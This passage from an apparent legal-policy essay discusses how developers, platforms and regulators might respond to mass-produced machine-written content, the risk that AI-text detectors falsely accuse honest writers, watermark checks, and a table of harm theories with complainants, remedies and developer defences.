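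Weedon and colleagues mention some measures that would directly affect volume. Developers could limit bulk publishing, make it harder to post automatically or charge more for large amounts of output. Platforms could stop paying for bulk content, as YouTube did in 2025 when it stopped sharing advertising revenue with channels that were clearly mass-producing videos. None of these measures requires anyone to decide whether a particular page is true. But they would also restrict some useful work, such as a charity's translation of thousands of health leaflets, so a developer would need a way to make exceptions.

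Enforcement can also harm innocent people. HaystackID points out that a tool that is right 98% of the time will misclassify 20,000 out of a million documents. Some of their authors will then have to prove that they wrote them, which is often impossible. For this reason, MIT's business school advises its teachers not to rely on detectors. Silbey and Hartzog add that policing can damage institutions that used to assume people were sincere. If a law made publishing unlabelled machine-written text an offence and relied on detectors for proof, it could easily destroy more trust among honest writers than the slop did.

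Checking text for a developer's watermark is less likely to lead to a false accusation of AI use than guessing from style, because a person's writing is very unlikely to contain the watermark by chance. But a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text, since someone may have removed it or used a system that never added one. Authorities can reduce the risk of false accusations by testing whether a developer's system adds watermarks, which doesn't involve accusing any writer.

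The table shows what each theory of the harm offers a complainant. The defences assume that the developer neither published the content nor advertised it falsely.

| Theory of the harm | Who could complain | Possible remedy | Developer's best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false page misleads a reader (case B) | The injured reader | Compensation for injury | Information is not a product, and someone else published it |
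| A false statement damages the person it describes | That person | Damages for defamation | Nobody believed it, or the developer took reasonable care |
| Fakes make people doubt true reports (case C) | Someone hurt by ignoring a true report | Compensation for injury | Nobody can trace the doubt to one system |
| Recipients have to check what senders did not | Courts, editors, employers and volunteers | Penalties for senders, or payment by market share if courts extended it | The sender chose not to check |
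| Accurate pages bury better ones (case D) | Competing writers, but only if someone advertised the pages falsely | Lost profits and an order to stop | The pages are true and honestly labelled |
| Shared trust declines | A state, a regulator or a consumer organisation | Fines, orders to mark content, or a clean-up fund | The system adds the required marks, and no court has recognised a public right to trust |
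| The information environment is itself wronged (case A) | A guardian, if a legislature appointed one | Removal or correction of the pages | The environment has no interests to set back |
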